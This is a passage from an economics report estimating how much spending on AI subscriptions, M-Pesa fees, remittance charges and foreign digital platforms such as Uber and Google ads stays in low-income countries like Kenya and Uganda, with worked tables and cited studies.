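A general doubling of prices is unlikely, though. Anthropic covers its costs at today's prices, excluding the donation charge, so OpenAI would lose customers to Anthropic if it doubled its prices. OpenAI can also spread the cost of its models over more customers, and its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 in one quarter. If demand slows, companies with fixed computing contracts will have idle capacity and a reason to cut prices. However, Muppidi reports in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own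 Gross Margin Forecasts* that OpenAI's server costs have grown faster than its revenue. Scarce chips could also push prices up for a while.

Free users are more exposed because they depend on a company's willingness to pay for them. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and in August it said they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), about 2% of its annualized revenue. Advertisers generally pay much less to reach people with little money to spend, so a chatbot funded only by advertising would probably offer less in low-income countries than in rich ones.

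### The small cuts along the way

Who keeps the money also depends on whether the customer buys directly or through a cloud company. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud company, OpenAI counts about 20 cents as its own revenue, according to Futurum Group, and the cloud company keeps the rest. Anthropic gets more than 40% of its revenue through Amazon, Google and Microsoft but does not disclose how much it pays them.

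Local intermediaries keep much less. An American company that takes card payments online typically pays its processor about 2.9% plus 30 cents, and another 1.5% if the card is foreign. For a $20 subscription paid with a foreign card, the fee is about $1.18. Part of that fee goes to the customer's bank, which usually also charges the customer 1–3% for paying in a foreign currency. A Ugandan bank might keep 3–5% of the payment in all, or $0.60 to $1. Several of Uganda's largest banks belong to foreign groups, so some of this money leaves the country as profit.

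A local reseller keeps more than the 3–5% of a card payment that stays in the country. If it adds 15% to the price, it keeps $13 of every $100 its customers spend. Of the $110 million, $3–6 million a year would stay in low-income economies before tax if customers paid by card, compared with about $14 million if they bought everything through local resellers.

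## How much of the value of mobile money stayed in poor countries?

Mobile money lets people store, send and receive money without a bank, through an account tied to their phone number. Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, launched the best-known service, M-Pesa, in 2007 on a platform owned by the British company Vodafone. As with AI, a foreign company owned the software, foreigners owned much of Safaricom, and customers paid for each use. Yet roughly three quarters of what Kenyans pay for M-Pesa stays in Kenya, while 3–5% of what a Ugandan pays by card for an AI subscription stays in Uganda.

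### How a transfer works

Suppose a worker in Nairobi wants to send 1,000 Kenyan shillings (KSh), about $8, to her mother in a village. She gives the cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who moves the same amount of electronic money from his M-Pesa balance to hers. She then sends it to her mother through a menu on her phone. Her mother transfers it to an agent near the village, who gives her cash. Under the tariff Safaricom introduced in 2023, the worker paid KSh 13 to send the money and her mother paid KSh 29 to withdraw it, for a total of 4.2% of the transfer. Deposits are free, but agents earn commissions on both deposits and withdrawals.

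Small transactions are free, up to KSh 100 for transfers between people and KSh 200 for merchants, according to Safaricom's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025). In the year to March 2026, 57.8% of transactions were free, according to Khusoko, a Kenyan business-news site. Fees on the rest, along with Safaricom's share of the charges on bank loans taken out through M-Pesa, brought in KSh 182.7 billion (about $1.4 billion) from 41 million active users, according to Citizen Digital's *Safaricom records Ksh.100B in profits as revenue hits Ksh.414B*.

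### Where KSh 100 of fees goes

Safaricom's accounts for the year to March 2025 allow a rough estimate. M-Pesa earned KSh 161.1 billion that year and paid KSh 37.3 billion of it, or 23%, to agents.

Safaricom does not publish M-Pesa's other costs separately, so the estimate assumes that the remaining KSh 77 was split in the same proportions as the KSh 285 billion that Safaricom's whole Kenyan business had left after direct costs such as commissions and handsets. Of that KSh 285 billion, 68 billion covered staff, the network and other running costs, 11 billion covered unpaid customer debts, 48 billion covered wear on equipment, 15 billion covered interest and other financial items, and 47 billion covered income tax. The remaining 95 billion was profit.

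The share of each item that stays in Kenya is a judgement. Staff are the largest running cost, and nearly all of them work in Kenya. Much of the network equipment comes from abroad, but Kenyans dig the trenches and build the masts.

| | Of KSh 100 in revenue | Share assumed to stay | Stays in Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' commissions | 23 | 100% | 23 |
| Staff, network and other running costs | 18 | 80% | 15 |
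| Debts that customers never paid | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| Wear on equipment | 13 | 30% | 4 |
| Interest and other financial items | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| Income tax | 13 | 100% | 13 |
| Profit | 26 | 52% | 13 |
| Total | 100 | | 74 |

The 52% in the profit row is an estimate of how much of Safaricom Kenyans own, based on its share register. In March 2025, a holding company for Vodafone and its South African subsidiary Vodacom owned 40% of Safaricom, the Kenyan treasury owned 35%, and other investors owned 25%. If foreigners held a third of the other investors' shares, Kenyans owned 52% of the company.

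Kenya also charges customers a 15% excise duty on transfer fees, which is not included in Safaricom's revenue. Counting this duty, about 77% of what customers pay stays in the country. The share falls to about 68% under less favourable assumptions about imports and shareholders, and rises to 84% under more favourable ones.

Uganda, a low-income economy, probably keeps a little less than Kenya. MTN, a South African company, and Airtel Africa own most of its two main operators. If foreigners own 80% of the business and its costs resemble Safaricom's, about KSh 66 of every KSh 100 stays in Uganda, before any taxes on fees or transfers. Most of the money stays even under foreign ownership because the service uses local labour and pays local tax.

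However, agents' share of revenue is shrinking. From the year ending March 2024 to the year ending March 2025, M-Pesa's revenue grew by KSh 21 billion while commissions fell by KSh 0.5 billion, because people increasingly pay shops and one another by phone without withdrawing cash. On the same assumptions, KSh 66 of every 100 stays in Kenya when a payment needs no agent, compared with KSh 74 when it does.

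### Who owns Safaricom now

The ownership figures may be out of date. On 30 June 2026 Vodacom bought another 20% of Safaricom, according to Vodacom's *Update on the Acquisition of a Further 20% Interest in Safaricom PLC* (2026). This raised its stake to 55%. Kenya's government sold 15% and Vodafone sold the other 5%, so only 15% of Safaricom moved from Kenyan to foreign ownership.

In September Kenya's High Court declared the government's sale void and ordered the shares returned to the state. Its reasons included poor public consultation and national security, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The Court of Appeal refused to suspend the ruling, as reported in The Rio Times' *Kenya Court Keeps Safaricom Sale Ruling in Force* (2026), and an appeal was still pending in November.

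If the sale stands, about KSh 4 less of every 100 will stay in Kenya. But according to Vodafone, the government received KSh 204 billion for the shares, equal to 17 years of dividends on them at the latest rate of KSh 2 a share. Whether Kenya loses from the sale depends on the price and on how the government uses the money.

### The fee for the software

Until 2020 Safaricom also paid Vodafone a licence fee for the M-Pesa platform. Press reports in 2019 put the fee at 2% of M-Pesa's revenue, which would have been about KSh 1.7 billion in its last year. Safaricom and Vodacom then bought the brand and the platform from Vodafone through a joint venture.

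That licence fee is the part of M-Pesa most like an AI payment, since it went to a foreign company for using its software. It was tiny compared with the cost of agents, staff and phone masts. But when the Kampala delivery firm buys AI, nearly all of the $100 pays for software and the computers that run it.

### What users gained

The economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri surveyed about 3,000 Kenyan households in 2008 and interviewed about 2,000 of them again in 2009. In *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (2014), they compared how households with and without M-Pesa, a mobile money service, coped with shocks such as illness, a lost job or a failed harvest. Households without M-Pesa cut their consumption by 7%, while those with it did not cut theirs. Users received more money, and from more relatives and friends.

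Early users were richer and better educated than other Kenyans, so they might have coped better with shocks even without mobile money. Jack and Suri therefore also used the fourfold growth in the number of agents, which gave some households easier access than others for reasons that had little to do with their own choices. In data from before 2007, they found no sign that places that later gained agents were already handling shocks better.

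In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), Suri and Jack followed about 1,600 of the households to 2014. They compared areas that gained many agents between 2008 and 2010 with areas that gained few. Consumption per person rose more where access had improved more, especially in households headed by women. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, 2% of Kenya's total, out of poverty, and that 185,000 women had moved from farming into business.

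Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere dispute this in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019). They argue that agents may have opened in places that were already doing better, so that prosperity attracted M-Pesa rather than resulting from it. They also object that Suri and Jack count new small businesses but not the ones that failed or lost customers to them, and that easy phone credit pushes people into debt. They add that Safaricom takes profits out of poor communities and passes much of the money to foreign shareholders.

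Randomised experiments avoid the problem of agents choosing where to open, because chance decides who gets access. In *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poor Rural Households* (2019), Christina Wieser and colleagues studied a randomised roll-out of agents in northern Uganda. In areas far from a bank, the share of people with their own non-farm business rose from 3.4% to 6.4%, and the share of households with very low food security fell from 62.9% to 47.2%. They found no effect on poverty. For *Poverty and Migration in the Digital Age* (2021), Jean Lee and colleagues taught a random group of poor rural families in Bangladesh, and their relatives in the city, to use mobile banking. Among active users, money sent home rose by 26% and rural consumption by 7.5%, though the migrants reported worse health.

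These experiments support the claim that mobile money helps families get through bad times. They give less support to the figure of 194,000 households, because it is extrapolated from a modest sample and new traders may have taken customers from older ones elsewhere.

The complaint about profits is correct but incomplete. On the estimate above, KSh 26 of every 100 leaves Kenya, about half of it as profit. The total outflow for the year to March 2026 comes to roughly KSh 48 billion ($370 million), which is 0.3% of GDP, or about $9 for each of 41 million users. Kenya is therefore better off with M-Pesa if the service is worth more than $9 a year to the average user, after subtracting the losses of the couriers and others it replaced. Avoiding one bus journey to deliver cash could save a user much of that amount.

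### What brought prices down

Competition cut prices most sharply in Senegal. Wave, a start-up with American investors, charged 1% to send money and nothing to deposit or withdraw it. In 2021 the leading operator, part-owned by France's Orange, cut its own prices to keep its customers. Senegalese users gained a great deal even though the newcomer was also foreign.

Kenya had less success with interoperability, which lets customers of one service send money to customers of another. Its operators linked their services in 2018, but Safaricom's rivals had few customers to link, and M-Pesa stayed dominant. In *Mobile Money, Interoperability, and Financial Inclusion* (2023), Markus Brunnermeier, Nicola Limodio and Lorenzo Spadavecchia found that interoperability lowered fees in several African countries, but that operators then had fewer towers, particularly in rural and poor districts. India and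 Brazil relied instead on public payment systems, UPI and Pix, on which people can send each other money for free.

Kenya's regulator had more effect on mobile money fees than competition did. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the central bank and the operators agreed to waive fees on transfers of up to KSh 1,000. The number of these transfers had more than doubled by October, although fear of handling cash must explain some of the increase. When charges returned in January 2021, they were lower, and transfers of up to KSh 100 stayed free.

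Safaricom benefited from this too. Its revenue per M-Pesa transaction, including free ones, fell from KSh 4.34 to KSh 3.94 in the year to March 2026, but customers made 25% more transactions and M-Pesa revenue rose by 13%. AI developers have similarly seen usage and revenue rise as token prices fell.

### What taxes did

In July 2018 Uganda imposed a 1% tax on the value of mobile-money transactions, including deposits, transfers and withdrawals. On the KSh 1,000 sent from Nairobi, such a tax would add about KSh 30 to the KSh 42 cost. Kenya's excise duty applies to the fee, not the amount sent, so it accounts for about KSh 5.50 of the KSh 42.

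Ugandans cut back on mobile money at once. The central bank told parliament that transactions in the first two weeks of July were worth 672 billion Ugandan shillings (about $180 million) less than in the first two weeks of June. The government soon halved the rate and limited the tax to withdrawals. When Tanzania introduced a levy in July 2021, transfers between people fell by more than a third within three months, according to the mobile operators' association GSMA. The government reduced the levy that September.

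Ghana began taxing electronic transfers at 1.5% in May 2022. The government expected the tax to raise 6.9 billion cedis in its first year, but cut the forecast to about 611 million within months. It lowered the rate in 2023 and abolished the tax in 2025. In all three countries people could return to cash, which is free to hand over and hard to tax, so operators lost fees and agents lost commissions.

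### What carries over to AI

Kenya would keep a much smaller share of spending on AI than it keeps of M-Pesa fees. M-Pesa needs someone in the village to exchange electronic money for banknotes, and Safaricom needs masts, Kenyan staff and a Kenyan licence. A developer in San Francisco can serve the same village with none of these. Kenya would therefore not receive the KSh 23 that the table shows for agents, or most of the KSh 15 for running costs. The income tax would go mainly to the American treasury, and the profit to shareholders who are rarely Kenyan. Kenya would keep only the few percent that goes to banks, plus any sales tax that the government manages to collect.

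Mobile money may even make the outflow larger. Safaricom and Visa offer a virtual card that lets M-Pesa customers pay foreign websites. The card removes one of the main obstacles to buying an AI subscription without a bank card, and Safaricom earns only part of the card fee.

Spending on mobile data is the exception. If a student in Nairobi uses a free chatbot over Safaricom's network, much of what she pays for data goes to Kenyan staff, taxes and shareholders. Most of what people on free plans spend to use AI may therefore stay in their own country.

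The evidence that users gained from M-Pesa applies only partly to AI. M-Pesa shows that a service can send hundreds of millions of dollars abroad and still leave a country better off. The $370 million it sent abroad from Kenya alone is more than three times the middle estimate of AI payments from all low-income economies combined. But M-Pesa replaced slow, expensive and risky ways of sending money, which nearly every family needed to do, and it reached most Kenyan households within a few years. AI has no comparable record in poor countries yet.

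Governments also have less power over AI companies than over mobile money operators. Kenya's central bank could press Safaricom to drop its fees because Safaricom needs permission to operate. Malawi's government lacks that power over a company whose computers are in Virginia. It can threaten to block the service, but a block would mostly hurt its own residents.

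## What do remittance fees show about keeping charges down?

Remittances, the money that migrants send home, are a closer parallel to AI than mobile money is, because the price of sending them is set mostly by foreign companies, in the country where the migrant works. Governments have promised for more than fifteen years to lower that price, and the World Bank has recorded it since 2008.

### Two charges in one price

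A *remittance corridor* is a route from one sending country to one receiving country, such as Britain to Uganda. Suppose a Ugandan nurse in Chicago sends her mother $200 through a money-transfer company. The company charges a visible fee of $5. It also gives 3,510 Ugandan shillings for each dollar when banks trade dollars at 3,600. Her mother receives 702,000 shillings instead of 720,000, and the company keeps the difference, which is worth another $5. The transfer has cost $10, or 5%. If the company dropped the fee, doubled the exchange-rate margin and advertised the transfer as free, it would still cost $10.

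Exchange-rate margins are hard to track because they change so often. *Tracking foreign exchange margins in remittances* (Devpolicy Blog, 2025) uses rates recorded over four weeks from comparison sites such as Monito, whose near-daily data show changes that the World Bank's quarterly averages hide.

### What it costs to send $200

The World Bank's *Remittance Prices Worldwide* (2024) gives the fullest breakdown of fees, covering 358 corridors at the end of 2024. An article by the payments company Inpay reports the World Bank's figures for the third quarter of 2025, and Arunjay Katakam's *Africa's WhatsApp Moment* (2026) reports the same quarter's figures for sub-Saharan Africa.

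| Cost of sending $200 | End of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World average | 6.26% | 6.3% |
| To sub-Saharan Africa | 8.16% | 8.46% |
| Through banks | 13.40% | 14.9% |
| Through post offices | 6.92% | 5.5% |
| Through money-transfer companies | 4.98% | 4.7% |
| Through mobile operators | 1.19% | 4.6% |

The 1.19% for mobile operators was a fluke. They made up less than 1% of the services in the sample, and one of their corridors ran from South Africa to Malawi, where a currency crisis had opened a wide gap between the official and street exchange rates and the measured margin swung from quarter to quarter. Costs also differ widely between destinations. Open Ordinal's *Sending money to Sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) calculates from World Bank data for early 2025 that the most expensive destination in the region cost 43.35% and the cheapest 3.01%. The median African destination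 cost 6.94%.

The number of remittance corridors where sending money costs more than 20% of the amount sent rose from six at the end of 2024 to 13 by the third quarter of 2025. Five of the six in 2024 carried money sent from sub-Saharan Africa, as did nine of the 13 in 2025.

The average cost of sending remittances has barely fallen since 2023. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial regulators, reported in November 2026 that sending $200 costs 5.7% on average, and 6.6% to sub-Saharan Africa. But 日本時事新聞's *海外送金の費用、3年でほぼ変わらず FSBがG20目標の2026年進捗報告* (2026) explains that the fall from 6.3% in 2023 came almost entirely from updating the local-currency amounts used to represent $200. When a currency weakens, the old local amount becomes worth less than $200, so a fixed fee takes a larger share of it. Without the update, the average would have been 6.2%.

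### What the fees add up to

Migrants sent $728.6 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2025, according to Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026). One percentage point of that is about $7.3 billion a year. Africa received $124.2 billion, according to 金融界's *2025年流向中低收入国家移民汇款达7286亿美元，国际农业发展基金报告披露* (2026), and one percentage point of that is about $1.2 billion.

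Multiplying the whole flow by 5.7%, the average fee for sending $200, gives $42 billion. That is too high because most people send more than $200 at a time, and the percentage falls as the amount rises. The FSB's average for $500 is 3.8%. The fees of $11.40 on $200 and $19 on $500 fit a fixed charge of about $6.30 plus 2.5% of the amount. Global Issues gives the typical transfer as $300–400, and sending $350 would cost about $15, or 4.3%. At that rate the annual bill is $32 billion. Busy corridors are also cheaper. At the end of 2024 the World Bank's average was 6.26% with all corridors counted equally, but 5.01% when weighted by the money sent through each. Adjusting for that lowers the bill to about $25 billion.

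By the same formula, sending $50 costs 15%. Katakam thinks this is why many migrants save up for one monthly transfer while their families run short of money between transfers.

Part of the fees goes to the local shop or bank that hands over the money, so they are not a pure loss to the receiving country. But they may cost the country more than the amount charged. *The Impact of Transaction Fees on Migrant Remittances* (2010), by Diego Aycinena, Claudia Martínez and Dean Yang, reports an experiment that gave Salvadoran migrants in the United States randomly assigned fee discounts. Lowering the fee by $1 led migrants to send about $25 more a month, mostly because they sent money more often.

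### Why prices stayed above 3%

The United Nations and the G20 group of large economies want the average cost of sending $200 to fall to 3% by 2030, with no route between two countries costing more than 5%. The average has fallen from 9.67% in early 2009, but it has stayed between 6% and 7% since 2019.

Exclusive contracts explain some of the early high prices. Western Union and MoneyGram operate in at least 90% of the corridors the World Bank tracks, and for years many of their contracts barred local agents from working for rivals. In countries that allowed only banks to pay out remittances, a contract with the few banks that had rural branches could shut competitors out of most of the country. In *Lost in Intermediation* (2014), Kevin Watkins and Maria Quattri of the think tank ODI blamed such arrangements for high charges, which they estimated cost Africa $1.8 billion a year.

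Regulation also keeps firms out. A new company needs a licence in each country it serves, and in the United States in nearly every state. It must check its customers' identities and screen transfers for money laundering. These checks cost about as much for a $50 transfer as for a $5,000 one. Banks may still refuse to serve the company. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest handler of money transfers to Somalia, because it feared penalties if criminals used such firms. Rules on data are tightening too. According to 日本時事新聞, 39 of the jurisdictions that answered a 2026 survey require companies to keep some data inside the country, up from 23 a year earlier, and eight of them offer no legal way to move it abroad.

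Thin currency markets raise the cost of sending money within Africa. Few dealers exchange Zambian kwacha directly for Kenyan shillings, so a company usually buys dollars with one currency and sells them for the other, paying a margin each time. allAfrica's *Policy Fragmentation, Dollar Dependence Stall Cross-Border Payments in Africa* (2026) puts the cost of sending $200 to another African country at up to 7.9%.

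### What has lowered them

Thorsten Beck and María Soledad Martínez Pería used the World Bank's prices for 119 corridors in *What Explains the Price of Remittances?* (2011). Prices were lower where more migrants used a corridor and more providers competed in it, and higher where banks had a larger share of the market. Because the study compares corridors with one another, part of the link between competition and lower prices may exist because companies choose to enter corridors that are already cheap to serve.

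Sending money from South Africa cost more than 20% of the amount sent in early 2013 and 10.8% at the end of 2024. In between, the central bank let specialised money-transfer firms operate without a partner bank. That probably helped lower prices, although they were falling elsewhere too, and South Africa is still the most expensive G20 country to send money from.

The best estimate of a single policy's effect is for fast payment systems, which move money between accounts at different banks within seconds. The World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home* reports that having one in either the sending or the receiving country cuts the cost of a $200 transfer by 0.3 to 1 percentage point, or $0.60 to $2. New transfer companies can use the system to pay recipients instead of hiring a chain of banks, and established ones then have to match their prices. The effect is useful but small,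 since the average cost is about three percentage points above the target.

The evidence on banning exclusive contracts is weaker. Nigeria and several other African countries have banned them, but currency crises, new digital services and licensing changes have also affected prices there, so the effect of the bans is hard to isolate.

Price comparison has worked for some senders. The World Bank averages the prices of the three cheapest services in each corridor that deliver within five days and that customers can reach. At the end of 2024 this average was 2.91%, below the target for the first time. A well-informed migrant could therefore save $6.70 on an average $200 transfer. Customers are slowly switching services. Revenue at the digital company Remitly rose 25% in the third quarter of 2025, according to FXC Intelligence, while Western Union's did not grow.

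Yet many people who could switch to a cheaper service don't. Nearshore Americas reports that 80% of migrants in the United States have bank accounts but more than 45% still send money through physical agents. Information alone seems to do little to change this. In *The Impact of Financial Literacy Training for Migrants* (2014), John Gibson, David McKenzie and Bilal Zia gave financial training to randomly chosen migrants in New Zealand and Australia. The migrants learned more about costs but did not change how much money they sent or how often. Other people can't switch. In 22 corridors, half of them leading to sub-Saharan Africa, the World Bank found no cheap service that met its conditions, and undocumented migrants often cannot pass the identity checks for digital services in any corridor.

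### Stablecoins and linked payment systems

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The nurse in Chicago could buy $200 of tokens and send them to her mother's phone for a few cents. Her mother would then sell them to an exchange or a local trader for shillings. Katakam expects this to undercut transfer companies as messaging apps undercut text messages, and emphasizes the $101 billion in cryptocurrency that sub-Saharan Africa received in a year. That figure is weak evidence about remittances because it includes trading and business payments.

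Sending the tokens is cheap, but buying and selling them adds fees. If buying costs 1% and selling costs 2–3%, the nurse pays $6–8, which is less than the African average but about what a good digital service already charges. Whoever exchanges the tokens for shillings also needs enough shillings on hand. *As payment rails are connected in Africa, currency liquidity is a challenge* (Orucho, 2026) describes the shortage of local currency as the remaining bottleneck for cross-border payments, and tokens do not remove it.

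The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, argued in 2025 that stablecoins perform poorly as money and make it easier to evade financial controls. A government whose citizens save in dollar stablecoins also loses some control over its own currency. The issuer keeps the interest on the dollars that back the stablecoins. If Africans held $1 billion of them and interest rates were 4%, issuers would earn $40 million a year, more than a third of the middle estimate for all AI payments from low-income economies.

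Linking national payment systems would let people send money abroad without tokens or a chain of banks. In February 2026 the Pan-African Payment and Settlement System connected more than 160 banks to over 80 members of Pesalink, a Kenyan network, for payments in local currency at any hour. The system faces the same shortage of currency. The World Bank considers international links worthwhile but slow, and would rather have governments let transfer companies use the domestic systems that governments already run.

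### Can AI buyers shop around?

AI customers can compare prices more easily than migrants can, because developers publish what they charge per million tokens. But models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so a lower price per token can still mean a higher bill. As with the exchange-rate margin, the buyer sees this difference only after choosing. The Kampala delivery firm can find out beforehand by testing a rival model. Running 300 of its customers' messages through the model, at 5,000 tokens each and $2 per million, would cost $3.

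For simple uses, where switching is easy, the AI model market resembles a busy remittance corridor with many digital providers. The chip market is more like Africa's currency trade, which customers cannot avoid by changing provider.

People who cannot pay an AI developer directly have the least choice. A student without a bank card uses whatever AI comes with her phone plan or messaging app, and the company providing it can shut out rival AI services. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to ban other companies' general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, while keeping its own. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule in Italy. Governments in poor countries could try the same, and they have more power over local phone companies that sell AI bundled with data than over Meta. They could ban exclusive deals between those phone companies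 and AI developers without the developers' cooperation.

Lower AI prices would save low-income economies little for now. Remittance prices have fallen by about a third since 2009, and the same proportional cut in AI prices, with no change in use, would save these economies roughly $40 million a year. Sub-Saharan Africa receives about $56 billion a year in formal remittances, so cutting their price by one percentage point would save $560 million a year, although the region includes richer countries such as Nigeria and Kenya.

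Another difference is that lower remittance fees bring more dollars into a country, because migrants send more home when fees fall. AI payments, however, have so far grown as tokens became cheaper, so a poor country that secures lower AI prices may get much more AI for its money and still send more dollars abroad.

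## How much of what digital platforms earn leaves the country?

A digital platform connects two groups of people, such as passengers and drivers or advertisers and readers, and charges at least one of them. Most platforms that people in poor countries use are foreign, like the AI developers. The share of what customers pay these platforms that stays in the country ranges from more than half to almost nothing, depending mainly on whether the service needs local workers.

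### A ride in Nairobi

Uber takes a commission from each fare, and the driver, who supplies the vehicle, keeps the rest. Before 2022 Uber took 25% in Kenya, its Estonian rival Bolt took 20%, and Little, a Kenyan company, took 15%, according to CIO Africa. After drivers in Nairobi protested, Uber cut its rate to 18%, and the government then made 18% the legal maximum for every company, according to Sama's *Kenya High Court Blocks 18% Commission Cap for Uber and Bolt* (2026).

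At that rate the driver gets KSh 82 of a KSh 100 fare, but some of the 82 also leaves Kenya because fuel and vehicles are imported. IDinsight's *Unveiling the driving gig economy* combined a survey of 987 motorcycle drivers on one Kenyan platform with the platform's records. In late 2024, full-time drivers who used only that platform took in KSh 238 an hour and kept KSh 102, or 43%, after running costs. If half of those costs stay in Kenya as fuel tax, repairs and interest, about KSh 59 of the driver's 82 stays.

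Uber publishes no accounts for Kenya, so its local spending has to be assumed. It pays for some local staff, advertising and driver bonuses. If these take a quarter of its commission, or KSh 4.50, about 63% of the whole fare stays in Kenya. That share would be 60% if Uber spent a tenth of its commission locally, and 66% if it spent two fifths. More of the fare leaves the country for fuel and vehicles (about KSh 23) than for Uber (about KSh 14), and a taxi driver without an app would need the fuel too.

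The cap therefore made little difference to the country. At a 25% commission, about KSh 19 of every KSh 100 in fares would have left Kenya, so the cap kept about KSh 5 more in the country. It mattered more to drivers, but nobody measured by how much. Platforms also found other ways to keep drivers. Bolt, for example, offered weekly fuel discounts and vehicle loans through a partner, according to Tech-ish's *Kenya Capped Ride-Hailing Commissions at 18%. Here's What Happened Next* (2026). In September 2026 the High Court blocked the cap on a petition from Bolt, because the government had never shown it was necessary. The government has 12 months to redo the rules.

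Tanzania capped ride-hailing commissions at 15%. Uber suspended its service in April 2022, returned after the regulator raised the cap to 25%, and left for good in 2026. *No Free Ride* (Aralu, 2026) describes how Bolt had stayed and taken much of the market. Uber is American and Bolt is Estonian, so the shift from one to the other did not increase the share of platform earnings that stays in Tanzania.

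The sums were often small. Uber said in 2023 that its Nigerian drivers together earned about 6.1 billion naira a year, according to New Vision's *Uber abruptly halts business in Uganda, Nigeria* (2026). If that was after a 25% commission, Uber took about 2 billion naira a year, or $1.5 million at the 2026 exchange rate. It left Nigeria and Uganda on 2 September 2026.

### Apps and advertisements

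How much of an in-app purchase leaves the country depends more on where the developer lives than on the app store's commission. Suppose a Kenyan spends $10 in a mobile game. Apple and Google have long taken 30% of such purchases from large developers and 15% from small ones, though courts and regulators are pushing these rates down. If the developer is Finnish, practically all of the $10 leaves Kenya. If the developer is a small one in Nairobi, $8.50 stays.

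Few app developers live in poor countries. *Winners and Losers in the Global App Economy*, a study by the research group Caribou Digital, examined the top-ranked apps and their developers in 37 national markets. According to Mozilla (2016), which funded the study, 81% of the developers were in high-income countries, and the ten leading countries captured an estimated 95% of the value. Developers in poorer countries also found it harder to sell abroad, with 69% appearing only in their home market, compared with 29% in high-income countries. The study is ten years old and covers only top-ranked apps, so it misses many small local developers, but those developers earn little, almost by definition. If Kenyans spend one app-store dollar in twenty on apps by Kenyan developers, about 4% of the money stays in Kenya after a 15% store commission. If they spend one dollar in five, 17% stays.

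Online advertising leaves a country with about as little. Suppose a Kampala shop buys $100 of advertising from Google, in the same mix that Google's customers worldwide bought in 2024. About $75 pays for ads beside search results, and Google shares none of that with anyone in Uganda. About $14 pays for ads on YouTube, where video makers typically get 55%, and about $11 for ads on other companies' websites, which get roughly 68%. Video makers and websites therefore receive about $15. If half of that goes to Ugandans, less than $8 stays in Uganda.

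When a shop buys ads through a local agency, more of its spending stays in the country. If the agency adds $15 to a $100 bill, about $23 of the $115 stays, or 20%. Nearly all of the money spent on Facebook and Instagram ads goes to Meta, so the agency's fee may be the only part that stays.

### When the platform is local

Little takes 15% of each fare but has to pay foreign companies for services such as cloud computing and digital maps. If those payments take up a quarter of its commission, about KSh 72 of a KSh 100 fare stays in Kenya, compared with KSh 63 for Uber. Local ownership adds only KSh 9 because Uber's drivers are Kenyan too.

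| Of every 100 the customer pays | Platform takes | Stays in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Ride through a foreign app | 18 | 63 |
| Ride through a local app | 15 | 72 |
| App-store purchase, if one dollar in twenty goes to local developers | 15–30 | 4 |
| Google advertisement bought directly | 85 | 8 |

These estimates are rough and don't account for any tax on the platforms, but the gap between rides and the other two is too wide to disappear with better data.

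Local companies can also be partly foreign-owned. SafeBoda, a motorcycle-taxi app built in Kampala, has Google and the German insurer Allianz among its investors, so part of any future profit will leave Uganda. Other local services include Kenya's Rapid Ride, which charges drivers a subscription instead of a commission (NTU, 2026), and LagRide, which the Lagos state government started in 2022.

Most local challengers don't last. Aralu cites an estimate that more than 2,500 ride-hailing apps tried to enter Nigeria while Uber was there, and names only a handful that gained a lasting presence. If a government favours a local platform, users may get worse service and the platform may still close after a few years.

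### Do drivers and sellers gain?

The platforms argue that even a high share of money staying in the country understates their benefit to it, because they bring drivers and restaurants customers they would not otherwise have found. Public First's *The Impact of Uber in Kenya*, a 2023 report that Uber commissioned, estimates that drivers earned an extra KSh 2.2 billion a year. Khusoko (2024) reports this as 37% more than they would earn from alternative work. The Public First report also estimates that Uber's food-delivery service added KSh 534 million in value for restaurants.

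On Uber's own figures, Kenyan drivers gained more than the country sent abroad, before counting any benefit to passengers. If the drivers' KSh 2.2 billion gain was a 37% increase over what they would have earned elsewhere, they earned about KSh 8.1 billion in all. At an 18% commission, Uber took about KSh 1.8 billion, of which about KSh 1.3 billion left Kenya. The drivers' gain would cover that outflow as long as they earned at least 20% more than they would have elsewhere.

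Independent surveys cast doubt on a gain that large. In the IDinsight survey, full-time motorcycle drivers cleared KSh 20,621 a month in November and December 2024, 5–36% more than similar jobs paid, but those months were unusually good. Over the whole second half of the year they cleared KSh 9,368 a month, less than the KSh 15,201 paid by the worst-paid of the similar jobs. The Kenyan drivers worked 66 hours a week on average, and in both periods they earned less per hour than people in other full-time jobs. Across India, Indonesia and Kenya, IDinsight found that drivers earned more per month than people in casual or low-skilled work, but not more per hour.

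Car drivers did not do much better. Julie Zollman surveyed 450 of them in Nairobi over six weeks in 2019 and summarises the results in *What does ride-hailing in Kenya show us*. About half rented their cars, and only 8% of the renters earned more than the hourly minimum wage, compared with about half of the drivers who owned their cars. The return on a rented car went to its owner, usually another Kenyan, so it stayed in the country but did not help the driver. Zollman also estimates that platforms had fewer than 17,000 drivers nationwide, many of whom had driven taxis before. Still, almost 80% of those surveyed considered the work dignified, largely because they no longer had to beg for customers or haggle over fares.

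None of these surveys shows what the same drivers would have earned without the apps. The nearest evidence comes from 193 people in the IDinsight study who had stopped driving for the platform. Most of those who moved to offline taxis or other apps earned less, though they also worked fewer hours. Of the 193, 44% had left because the platform suspended them rather than by choice.

Passengers probably gained more than drivers. In *The Demand for Mobility* (2021), Peter Christensen and Adam Osman gave randomly chosen Uber customers in Cairo a 50% discount. These customers took more than four times as many Uber trips, and their total travel rose by over 40%. The effects were larger for women, who had travelled less and felt unsafe on public transport. National income includes little of this kind of benefit.

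The best experiment on sellers comes from China. In *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce* (2021), Victor Couture, Benjamin Faber and colleagues studied a programme that brought online shopping and selling to randomly chosen villages. They found little sign that rural producers or workers earned more. The gains went to a minority of households, mostly younger and richer ones, who could now buy goods more cheaply.

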